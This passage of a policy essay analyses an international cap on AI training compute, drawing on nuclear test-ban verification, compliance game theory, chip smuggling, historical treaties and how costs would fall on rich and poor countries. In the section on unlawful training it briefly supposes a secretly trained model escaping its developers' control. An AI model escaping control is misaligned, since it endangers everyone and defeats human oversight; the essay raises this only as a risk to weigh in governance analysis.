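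Meanwhile, a debate had begun about how much lower the limit could go. In *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) examined a limit well below 150 kilotons, when the Reagan administration rejected a complete ban. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment, the US Congress's research agency on technology, published its own assessment, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*.

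| Size of explosion | The agency's assessment |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | Stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor tests with high confidence |
| Between 1–2 and 10 kilotons | Monitoring would also need stations inside the country and restrictions on large chemical explosions |
| Below 1–2 kilotons | No convincing evidence that monitors could identify hidden tests |

The main worry was that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which might make the signal up to 70 times weaker. If nobody tried to evade detection, outside stations could identify explosions of about 1 kiloton. The possibility of evasion therefore raised the limit of confident monitoring about tenfold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate a similar effect for data centres, where detection is fairly reliable from about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but uncertain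 up to 100,000 if somebody is.

The lowest nuclear test limit that monitors could check depended on how much access the Soviet Union would grant. Most experts thought a limit of about 5 kilotons was feasible with good stations inside the country and strict rules on testing, and individual estimates ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons. The parties to a compute cap could likewise make a lower cap enforceable by agreeing to more intrusive inspections before they set its level.

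The comparison makes a compute cap look better than it should, for two reasons. First, instruments can record the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, whereas training on a hidden cluster may produce no signal that outsiders can detect. Second, a single test slightly above 150 kilotons did little to change the balance between the superpowers, but the effects of one training run above the danger point might be irreversible.

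### Why an easily checked cap may not be safe

The amount of compute that makes a model dangerous does not depend on inspectors' abilities, so even a perfectly enforced cap can be too high. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that larger runs are easier to notice and that this favours a higher cap, but gave the point little weight when it chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

The Office of Technology Assessment said that some explosions would always be too small to detect, but a complete nuclear test ban could still be worthwhile if its benefits outweighed the harm from any tests that monitors missed. It called the decision about how much verification is enough a political judgement.

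Under the invented normal distribution, the danger point has a 25% chance of lying below 10^26 FLOP and a 2.3% chance of lying below 10^24. If the parties set the cap at 10^24 and there is a 10% chance that somebody trains a model with 10^26 FLOP without being caught, the chance that any run passes the danger point is about 4.6%. Under a cap of 10^26 that developers use in full, it is 25%. A lower cap that is only partly enforceable can therefore be much safer than a higher one that is fully enforceable, though the advantage shrinks as cheating becomes more likely.

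A cap that is easy to check today may become hard to check. Suppose the parties choose 10^26 FLOP because they can find clusters of 13,000 chips. If training methods improve tenfold a year, two years later a developer could reach the same capability with 10^24 FLOP, which takes only 130 chips. The parties would then have to either lower the cap to a level they can't reliably check or let the danger grow. They could check a lower cap more reliably if they had already found most of the hidden chips and tracked every new one.

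## Allowing for cheating, withdrawal and training abroad

The last example assumed a 10% chance that somebody breaks the cap, whatever its level. In practice the chance probably rises as the cap falls, because a stricter limit gives governments and companies more reason to evade it. A cap could even be so strict that it leads to more dangerous training than it prevents.

### A government's decision to comply

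Suppose a government would gain G by secretly training above the cap. If the chance of detection is q and the penalty is P, cheating costs it q × P on average. Fear of rivals adds to the temptation. Let r be the chance, in the government's own estimate, that a rival is already cheating, and let D be the harm it would suffer by obeying while that rival pulled ahead. It complies if

q × P > G + r × D

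If cheating would gain a government $20 billion and the penalty is $100 billion, a government that trusts its rivals complies when the chance of detection is above 20%. If it sees a 30% chance that a rival is cheating, and thinks falling behind would cost $50 billion, it complies only when the chance of detection is above 35%. So if inspectors catch 30% of violations, two such governments will both comply while they trust each other, and both cheat once each suspects the other to that degree. Better inspections help by raising the chance of detection and by lowering each government's estimate of the chance that its rival is cheating.

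A lower cap increases G, because the best lawful model is further behind what a violator could build. It often reduces q too, since the smallest violation takes fewer chips and is harder to detect. But it doesn't make a run of any given size easier to hide, since a secret run of 10^26 FLOP needs as many chips under a cap of 10^24 as under one of 10^25.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is optimistic about q, arguing that inspectors working inside AI companies and data centres could make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved run unnoticed. That is plausible for sites the inspectors know about, but not for hidden ones.

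P may be the weakest part of the inequality. The other parties could cut off a small country's supply of chips, but they have few ways to punish the United States or China. The main penalty for either would be that the other resumed training, and this would not deter a country that expects the agreement to collapse anyway.

### Covert training, withdrawal and relocation

A government that leaves the agreement openly doesn't have to worry about detection. Its withdrawal can do more damage than a single secret run, because the remaining parties may resume training too. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project team gives the agreement in Plan A, its slowdown scenario, roughly a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year, or 18% over a three-year cap.

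Companies can also move their training to a country outside the agreement. Chinese companies did something similar when American export controls stopped them from buying the best chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, they legally rented the same chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power. The United States has since tightened the rules, and Tencent's president has admitted that the company's model training will slow down. So companies can quickly move more training abroad, but the country that controls the chips can restrict this.

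One well-equipped outsider would be enough to undermine a cap. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) describes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At about a kilowatt per chip, it could hold five million H100s and reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over two days. Egan also warns that relying too heavily on export restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. A cap could have the same effects if its members denied chips to everyone who refused to join.

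A lower cap makes it easier to move training abroad, because many more countries can host the 130 H100s that would break a cap of 10^24 FLOP than the 130,000 that would break a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

### When a stricter cap backfires

A stricter cap raises the total risk if it adds more risk from unlawful training than it removes from lawful training. Let F again be the probability that the cap is too high, and let V be the probability that the danger point lies below the size of the run that an unlawful developer would attempt. If u is the chance that somebody carries out such a run, and developers use the cap in full, the probability that somebody trains a dangerous model is

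F + u × (V − F)

A dangerous model may also be more likely to cause a catastrophe if somebody trained it unlawfully. If it is m times as likely to do so, the total risk is proportional to F + m × u × (V − F). Lowering the cap reduces F, but it raises the total risk if the second term rises by more than F falls.

The table uses the invented normal distribution from earlier sections, centred on 10^27 FLOP. It assumes that unlawful developers would train with 10^26 FLOP and that the chance of such a run is 10% before the parties lower the cap.

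| Change in the cap | Fall in the probability that it is too high | Backfires if the chance of an unlawful run rises from 10% to more than | The same, if unlawful models are twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | 6.8 points | 37% | 22% |
| 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 points | 17% | 13% |
| 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP | 0.3 points | 11% | 10.5% |

Lowering the cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP backfires only if unlawful training becomes almost four times as likely. Lowering it from 10^23 to 10^22 backfires after even a slight increase, because little risk from lawful training remains to be removed. The possibility of cheating is therefore a much better argument against a very low cap than against tightening a loose one. This argument becomes stronger if violators can carry out larger runs. If they could reach 10^27 FLOP, the 37% in the first row would fall to 23%.

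The same formula works for withdrawal. Suppose the agreement has an 18% chance of collapsing, and developers would train with 10^27 FLOP if it did. Lowering the cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP still reduces the risk unless it raises the chance of collapse above about 30%.

### Whether unlawful models would be more dangerous

A developer who breaks the cap is probably in a hurry, either to overtake a rival or to finish before inspectors arrive. Roussel and colleagues treat safety as something that slows development, since testing and gradual release take time, and cite earlier work in which competing developers skimp on safety to win. A secret project also can't admit outside evaluators, and its staff can't report an accident without revealing the violation.

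Companies that copy other companies' models provide some indirect evidence. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that a White House memo warned that foreign companies can strip out security protections when they copy American models through distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of releasing near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But both accusers have an interest in stopping their competitors, and neither was describing secret training.

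Secrecy might make misuse by criminals less likely, because a government hiding a violation wouldn't publish the model's weights or offer it to millions of customers. But secrecy would do nothing to stop the model from escaping its developers' control, and it would delay outside help. A value of m above one therefore seems reasonable for loss of control, but less so for misuse.

### When self-interest is enough

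A government may comply because it fears what it would be training, as well as because it fears a penalty. In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues explore this by modelling two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. In the model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both states, while a winner that paused has no chance of causing one.

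A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If s is a state's own level of safety (1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races) and s′ is its rival's, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(lose) × [s′ × (1 − W) − (1 − s′) × C]

Racing improves a state's odds of winning, and the size of the improvement depends on technological uncertainty, σ, which measures how unsure the states are about what superintelligence requires. With σ at 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

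Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. If both states pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that races alone gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.45), or about 0.33, so it has no reason to break a mutual pause. But a state whose rival is already racing gets about −0.19 by pausing and −0.03 by racing, so it races too. Whether the states pause or race therefore depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

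The next table gives the values of C that lead to each of the four outcomes in the model, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. In the last column, one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice.

| Outcome | What the states do | C between equal states | C with a clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause if they trust each other; otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
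| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other state races | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

Pausing becomes easier when winning matters less. If W is 0.7, equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches about 0.8. More technological uncertainty has a similar effect, since neither state can be confident of gaining from a race. If the risk is 5% rather than the assumed 15%, C has to reach about 2.9 before a mutual pause between equal states is stable.

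The model leaves out much that would matter for a cap. The states move only once, there are no inspections, and each state acts as a single rational person. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They also suggest adding a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety. Most proposed caps are closer to that option than to a complete pause.

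The important factor is how bad each government believes a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing warnings by researchers, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence delayed until it is demonstrably safe. But American polls are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, and Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins".

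How willingly governments comply also depends on the level of the cap. A government that believes the danger point is near 10^27 FLOP has its own reasons not to train a model that large, but no such reason to avoid a run of 10^25 FLOP, which it thinks is safe. If the parties set the cap well below the level that governments fear, they have to rely on inspections and penalties to prevent runs between the two levels.

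### What China would do if America slowed down

American opponents of a slowdown usually argue that China would keep going and take the lead. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that Chinese models are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. They follow it by training on the outputs of American models, adopting methods that American companies have already proven, and buying training data once it gets cheaper.

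The larger figure comes mainly from a comparison of computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that the Chinese companies close half of that lead through distillation. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time, American companies that gave up half of their computing power would lose a little over three of the 13 months.

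ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of new models might not shrink the lead at all. If imitation saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold each model back for six months longer, the Chinese companies have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the current gap between U.S. and Chinese AI at only two to three months. Hindustan Times reports a gap of three to six months and cites Saif Khan's estimate that it could almost double without distillation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the gap could widen to nine months because of the new limits on renting chips and on distillation. If the smallest estimate is right, even a modest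 slowdown could end the U.S. lead.

Some people in the Chinese industry also doubt that imitation can put them ahead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly said that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but that the company would struggle to overtake anyone.

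These estimates support a moderate American slowdown, but not a strict cap that only the United States obeys. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much training compute as a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow, so Chinese companies could overtake American ones by continuing what they already do. The estimates are more reassuring about a cap that both countries join and China later leaves, because Chinese companies would then have no newer American models to follow.

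China's dependence may not last. Mint cites a forecast by the bank UBS that domestic manufacturers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% last year. But that is a share of China's market, which could still be short of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

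### Warships, refrigerants and smuggled chips

Earlier limits that some governments or traders thought too strict or unfair show how compliance breaks down. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, and allowed no new battleship above 35,000 tons. The parties scrapped many ships and mostly stopped building battleships for over a decade. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the limit held without inspectors. But the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the navies competed to build the largest ones allowed. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed most of that gap, though Japan and Italy still built some cruisers heavier than they declared.

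This cheating was minor compared with Japan's withdrawal. Many Japanese officers thought the ratio humiliating, although Japan's smaller economy would probably have left it further behind in an unlimited race. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who negotiated the treaty, had accepted it partly for that reason. Japan later demanded equality, and in December 1934 gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old size limit, and in 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

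The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to protect the ozone layer, survived much more cheating. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs for most uses by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Millions of refrigerators and car air conditioners in rich countries still needed CFCs, which developing countries could still legally make, and a black market appeared. Estimates from the 1990s put the illegal trade at tens of thousands of tonnes a year. The world had used roughly a million tonnes a year before the phase-out, so smuggling offset only a small part of the reduction.

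Compliance improved because substitutes became available, richer countries paid much of the cost for poorer ones, and members restricted trade with countries that had not joined. In 1997 the parties also agreed to license imports and exports. Scientists could check the result by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell again.

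Training runs don't leave a trace in the atmosphere as CFC emissions do, and small failures would matter more under a compute cap. A CFC ban still achieves most of its benefit if smugglers supply 3% of the old quantity, but a single dangerous training run could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Chip smuggling is the closest of these cases to a compute cap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. By the chip counts in the previous section, that would be enough for about five simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^27 FLOP, or about 5,000 of 10^24 FLOP, although these chips have many owners and other uses.

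The estimate for 2025 alone is about three times that for 2024. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to tighter controls, which made smuggling more profitable. The growing supply of more powerful chips also contributed. More recent evidence suggests that the problem is still large:

- Trade records for 2024 and 2025 show China importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, which recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.
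- C4ADS (2026) says that its own count of diverted chips, published in September, is almost certainly too low.
- In late September, American prosecutors charged a company owner with smuggling more than $300 million of hardware, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

Enforcement has had some success. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that American authorities have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours, though some of that trade may have moved elsewhere. Epoch AI assumes in its model that investigators and journalists have uncovered about a quarter of diverted chips. At that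 rate, a penalty deters smugglers only if it exceeds four times their gain.

Given the American advantage, the controls seem unlikely to have left China with more computing power than it would have bought without them. But these figures show how hard it is to enforce a limit on a country that never accepted it. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. Under an international cap, the Chinese government would have agreed to the limit and would have to enforce it, which could make smuggling much harder.

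### Keeping both governments in the agreement

Friedman argues that inspectors can tell governments whether somebody has broken a promise, but can't give them a reason to keep their own promises as technology, leaders and relative power change. He thinks Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under international inspection. Plan A offers them access to American algorithms and time to catch up to win them over, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make.

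Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also thinks that China will reject an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual deal. Such a threat might persuade China to sign, but Japan's withdrawal shows that signing does little to keep a government in an agreement once it comes to see the terms as an insult. Unequal burdens under a compute cap could cause the same resentment.

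Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and fixed withdrawal periods. A withdrawal period gives the other parties time to respond, as Japan's two years' notice did. It protects them less under a compute cap than under a naval treaty, because a country that has kept its chips can finish a dangerous training run within months of leaving, while a battleship takes years to build. The parties could require a departing country to keep its large clusters under inspection until the notice period ends, and agree in advance to cut off its supply of new chips if it refuses.

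## Working out which countries bear the cost

A government can't work out from the world total for each loss how much of it would fall on its own people. Two caps with the same total loss can burden different countries, and governments that think their share is unfair are less likely to join the agreement or stay in it.

### Countries that train models or make chips

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. It also reports that in May 2025, Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters, although they have long had powerful scientific computers.

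The United States and China train most of the large models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. Many of these models were well below the frontier, but Poleg's analysis of Epoch AI's database finds that the United States and China also account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

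A high cap of 10^27 FLOP would directly restrict developers in only two or three countries, because few others could pay around a billion dollars for a run that size. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would restrict developers in more countries, since a run that size costs only about a million dollars. India, for instance, is spending public money on its own models through the IndiaAI Mission, according to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*. The lower cap could limit that programme, but the higher one probably wouldn't.

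The United States would give up the most under a strict cap, because its companies have the money and chips for the largest training runs. It would also lose part of its lead over China. In return, its companies would no longer have to outspend one another on ever larger models. They could also keep their powerful models if the treaty exempted existing ones, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

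China and countries with smaller AI industries, such as South Korea and France, would give up their own larger training runs but gain time to catch up. American companies have far more computing power than their rivals, but this matters less if every new model has to fit under the same cap. A French or Korean company could afford a run of 10^24 FLOP almost as easily as OpenAI could. American companies could still run more experiments and serve more customers, though, and their rivals would have no stronger new models to learn from.

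Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan supply chips or the machines and materials for making them. Stanford HAI reports that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A cap would limit the size of training runs rather than the number of chips people can buy, so the suppliers' losses would depend on how quickly customers found other uses for the chips. Inspectors couldn't track new chips without help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, so those two could demand compensation more effectively than most countries.

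### Countries that only use models

Most countries neither train large models nor make advanced chips. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of public cloud computing that divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

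People in poorer countries also use AI less. Microsoft estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South (Il Sole 24 Ore, *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa*, 2026). These figures are approximate because they come from Microsoft's own usage data, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Google also found that AI use per person closely tracks GDP per person (邱, *AI也有貧富差距*, 2026).

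JC's *Revolução da IA acelera em ritmo desigual* (2026) attributes the gap to unreliable electricity, poor internet coverage and insufficient training, not a lack of interest. Bika's *2bn still offline as AI era takes off* reports International Telecommunication Union figures for 2026 that show how large some of these obstacles are.

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
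| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% |
| People aged 10 or over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| Mobile data used per subscription each month | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

A cap would at first take little from people who can't get online, but they would lose more later, when they had better connections and the available models had stopped improving. JC links rapid growth in AI use in Asia to models that handle local languages better. In Japan, for example, accuracy on local professional exams rose from around 50% in earlier models to over 90%. Speakers of languages that models still handle badly may therefore have more to gain from the next models than English speakers do.

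Some of this progress doesn't need larger training runs. Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) describes Sunflower, a Ugandan system that gives farmers weather updates and advice in more than 30 local languages. Its developer adapted Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Kenyan entrepreneur spent about $25,000 adapting and maintaining another Chinese model to search legal records, and says a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million.

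Even if he had spent all $25,000 on training, he could have bought only about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of what the draft treaty allows for further training of an old model. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also argues that developing economies can gain most from cheap, specialised "small AI" in local languages. But Xinhua, a Chinese state media outlet, gives no figures for harvests or incomes. These projects also still depend on models that somebody else trained, so a cap that restricted Alibaba would affect Ugandan farmers too.

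The medical losses could be much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect faster AI progress to prevent deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. Most of those deaths would otherwise occur in poorer countries, since about 95% of malaria deaths today are in Africa. Losses in schooling could also fall mostly on poorer countries if better AI tutors helped most where teachers are scarce, although that benefit is more speculative.

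### A shared risk with two votes

Every country would suffer from an irreversible catastrophe, including those that had never trained a model. Roughly four out of five of the people at risk live outside the United States and China. Yet under the draft treaty, these two countries would be the only initial members of the council that can block changes to the cap.

The best cap for a country depends on its share of each loss. Suppose the world's loss ratio is 1,000, every life counts equally, and a country considers only its own people. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If it received 40% of the benefits of the models a cap forbids, its loss ratio would be 100. A country with the same population that received 0.4% of the benefits would have a loss ratio of 10,000.

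With the invented normal distribution from earlier sections, the best cap would be 10^23.2 FLOP for the United States and about 10^21 for the poorer country. The poorer country would prefer a cap more than a hundred times lower because it shares fully in the risk but gets almost none of the benefits. If better models would bring it large gains in health and farming, the two countries' preferred caps might be much closer.

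### Equity weights

Counting losses in dollars understates what poor people lose. A $100 loss may cost a rich family a restaurant meal and a poor family a child's school fees. Economists can adjust for this with equity weights, which multiply each loss by

w = (reference income / person's income)^η

where η measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. It plays the same role as the risk aversion in Weitzman's model. If η is 1, a dollar counts ten times as much for somebody with a tenth of the reference income. The British Treasury's guidance uses 1.3, which makes the weight about 20, and a value of 2 makes it 100.

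A simple example has two countries with 100 million people each. Average income is $50,000 in the rich country and $5,000 in the poor one. Every person loses $100 for each factor of ten by which the cap is too low, so *a* is $20 billion. Each life is valued at $1 million, and a cap above the danger point has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so the expected loss *L* is $20 trillion.

Suppose the countries are considering raising their cap from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. Under the normal distribution, the increase adds 0.34 percentage points to the probability that the cap is too high and recovers the benefits of one factor of ten in training compute.

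| How the countries count income | Benefit of raising the cap | Added expected loss from catastrophe | Better cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts the same | $20 billion | $68 billion | 10^22 FLOP |
| A poor person's dollar counts ten times as much | $110 billion | $68 billion | 10^23 FLOP |

The weights reverse the choice here because poor people lose as many dollars as rich people. If poor people lost only $10 each, the same share of income as in the rich country, the weighted benefit would be $20 billion and the lower cap would still be better. The higher cap becomes better once each poor person loses more than about $58. The parties therefore need both a value for η and an estimate of how much poorer countries would lose.

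The catastrophe loss needs no further weight in this example because it already counts every life equally. Analysts often value lives by what people would pay for greater safety, which gives lower values in poor countries. If those values are proportional to income and η is 1, equity weights exactly cancel this difference. Applying the weights to lost income but not to lives valued this way would bias the calculation towards too high a cap.

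### When people expect no share of the gains

People may want to stop AI because they fear that others will get the benefits. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models a household that can block AI development. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper.

In the paper's example, there is a 1% chance each year of a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50%. The household starts with 70% of all consumption, and the owners of private AI companies have the rest. If the jump happens without causing extinction, the household's share has a 70% chance of rising to 100% and a 30% chance of falling by half. If its share falls, the household consumes 25% less than before, even though total consumption has risen.

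The household can block the jump by permanently giving up 1% of its consumption. It does so because it is very risk-averse, even though total gains exceed total losses and a good outcome is more than twice as likely as a bad one. If it could buy shares in the private AI companies, it could secure the 50% gain in either case and would allow development.

The result depends heavily on how risk-averse the household is. Leaving extinction aside, the jump would raise its consumption by about 73% on average. With a risk aversion of 10, as in the example, the gamble is still as bad as a certain loss of 14%. With a risk aversion of 2, which Weitzman thought plausible, it is as good as a certain gain of 38%, so the household would have no reason to block it. Chen also warns in the preface that the general result is incorrect as written but holds if the model excludes extinction risk.

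The model concerns investors in a single economy, but a country without AI companies is in a similar position. Its workers could lose income to foreign AI systems, and its government can't tax the owners of those systems. Such a country could reasonably support a strict cap even if larger models would make the world richer overall.

Chen proposes redistribution as the remedy. In a more extreme example, total output rises tenfold but the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if 27% of the revenue were wasted. But no government has the power to collect that tax between countries. A promise to share the gains after they arrive may not persuade anyone, so poorer countries have reason to ask for benefits when they sign.

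### What developing countries want and what China offers

Developing countries have mostly asked for access to AI. Officials from Pakistan, Zambia and the Maldives spoke at a Chinese government event at a United Nations summit in July 2026. A recurring theme of the event was that AI's benefits shouldn't go mainly to a few rich nations, according to Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026). India has called for wider access to compute, data and models. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recommends technical standards that suit places with limited internet access, and money for joint research projects. These positions are only indirect evidence of what these countries would think of a cap.

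In September 2026, China responded with its own offer when President Xi Jinping proposed a China-led open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of 11 emerging economies. The Indian Express reports that the community would help members develop and use large language models, and that Xi separately proposed a shared cloud platform. In July, he had promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. That month, 29 countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, also signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026).

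The BRICS declaration left out Xi's plan and called more generally for better access to AI resources, along with safety and reliability. ETV Bharat takes this as a sign that members such as India and the United Arab Emirates have not fully accepted China's vision. China could raise the plan again when it chairs the group in 2027. But *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing was also considering curbs on its own models at the time. Countries that rely on these models therefore can't be sure that future versions will stay open.

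American models carry a similar risk. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that sudden US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models caused massive disruption for foreign companies and governments in 2026. If relations sour, a country can lose access to a model it rents but keep using an open model it has already downloaded.

An open-source network could exist alongside a cap as long as its new models stayed within the limit. A strict cap might make the network more attractive, because new closed models would have no advantage in training compute over open ones. But if the cap were too high, an open network could spread a dangerous model to dozens of countries before anyone recognised the danger.

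### Bargains in earlier treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five of its members to have nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them. In exchange for giving up the weapons and accepting inspections, the others have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members promise to help one another use it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, also helps poorer countries with uses such as radiotherapy and pest control. The five nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

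This bargain has lasted more than half a century, but many countries think the nuclear powers have not kept their side of it. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the nuclear powers took part. Peaceful assistance can also spread dangerous abilities. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor Canada supplied for peaceful purposes.

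A compute cap would apply the same rule to every country but could create a similar divide. If existing models remain legal, the United States would keep models trained with hundreds of times the compute that other countries would be allowed to use. Those countries might see the cap as a way to protect the American lead.

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year could delay the controls by ten years. In 1990, the members created a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra cost of switching to substitutes, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. The fund was to have $160 million for its first three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty, which both did within two years.

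Developing countries also have power over the money. They hold seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's executive committee, and a decision that goes to a vote needs a majority of both the developing-country members and the developed-country members.

### What a cap could offer in return

A ten-year grace period would not work for the cap itself, because a single model trained above the danger point could be catastrophic wherever its developer was based. The parties could instead give poorer countries more time to register small clusters, or pay for their inspections. Since these countries train almost no large models, compensation would help them more than a delay.

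Shared access to existing models is the closest equivalent to peaceful nuclear technology. The companies that own the strongest models could provide them at cost for medicine, farming and education, under a treaty guarantee that no government would cut off a member that followed the rules. This would spread the benefits without sharing the models' weights, though governments would have to trust foreign companies with their data. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests sharing the benefits of existing AI as part of an agreement to halt further development, but also raises the question of what members could do if whoever controlled the technology broke the agreement.

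The parties could also share the results of training runs they allow as exceptions. For instance, if inspectors approved a medical training run above the cap, every member could have the right to use the resulting model. That would give poorer countries the benefits of larger runs where they need them most, without raising the cap for everybody.

Payments would be harder to calculate than under the Montreal Protocol, because losses from models that were never trained can't be invoiced. But compensating the poorest countries might be cheap. Low-income countries together produce roughly $600 billion a year, so half a percentage point of lost growth would cost them about $3 billion for each year of delay. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. These funds could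 pay for electricity and internet access first, since free access to a model is of little use to the two-thirds of people in low-income countries who aren't online.

An agreement can combine benefits for members with restrictions on outsiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal under which certified countries would limit trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as the Montreal Protocol limited trade in CFCs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further and would let only its members own AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. A poor country that had no part in choosing the cap might then have to accept it to keep its AI chips.

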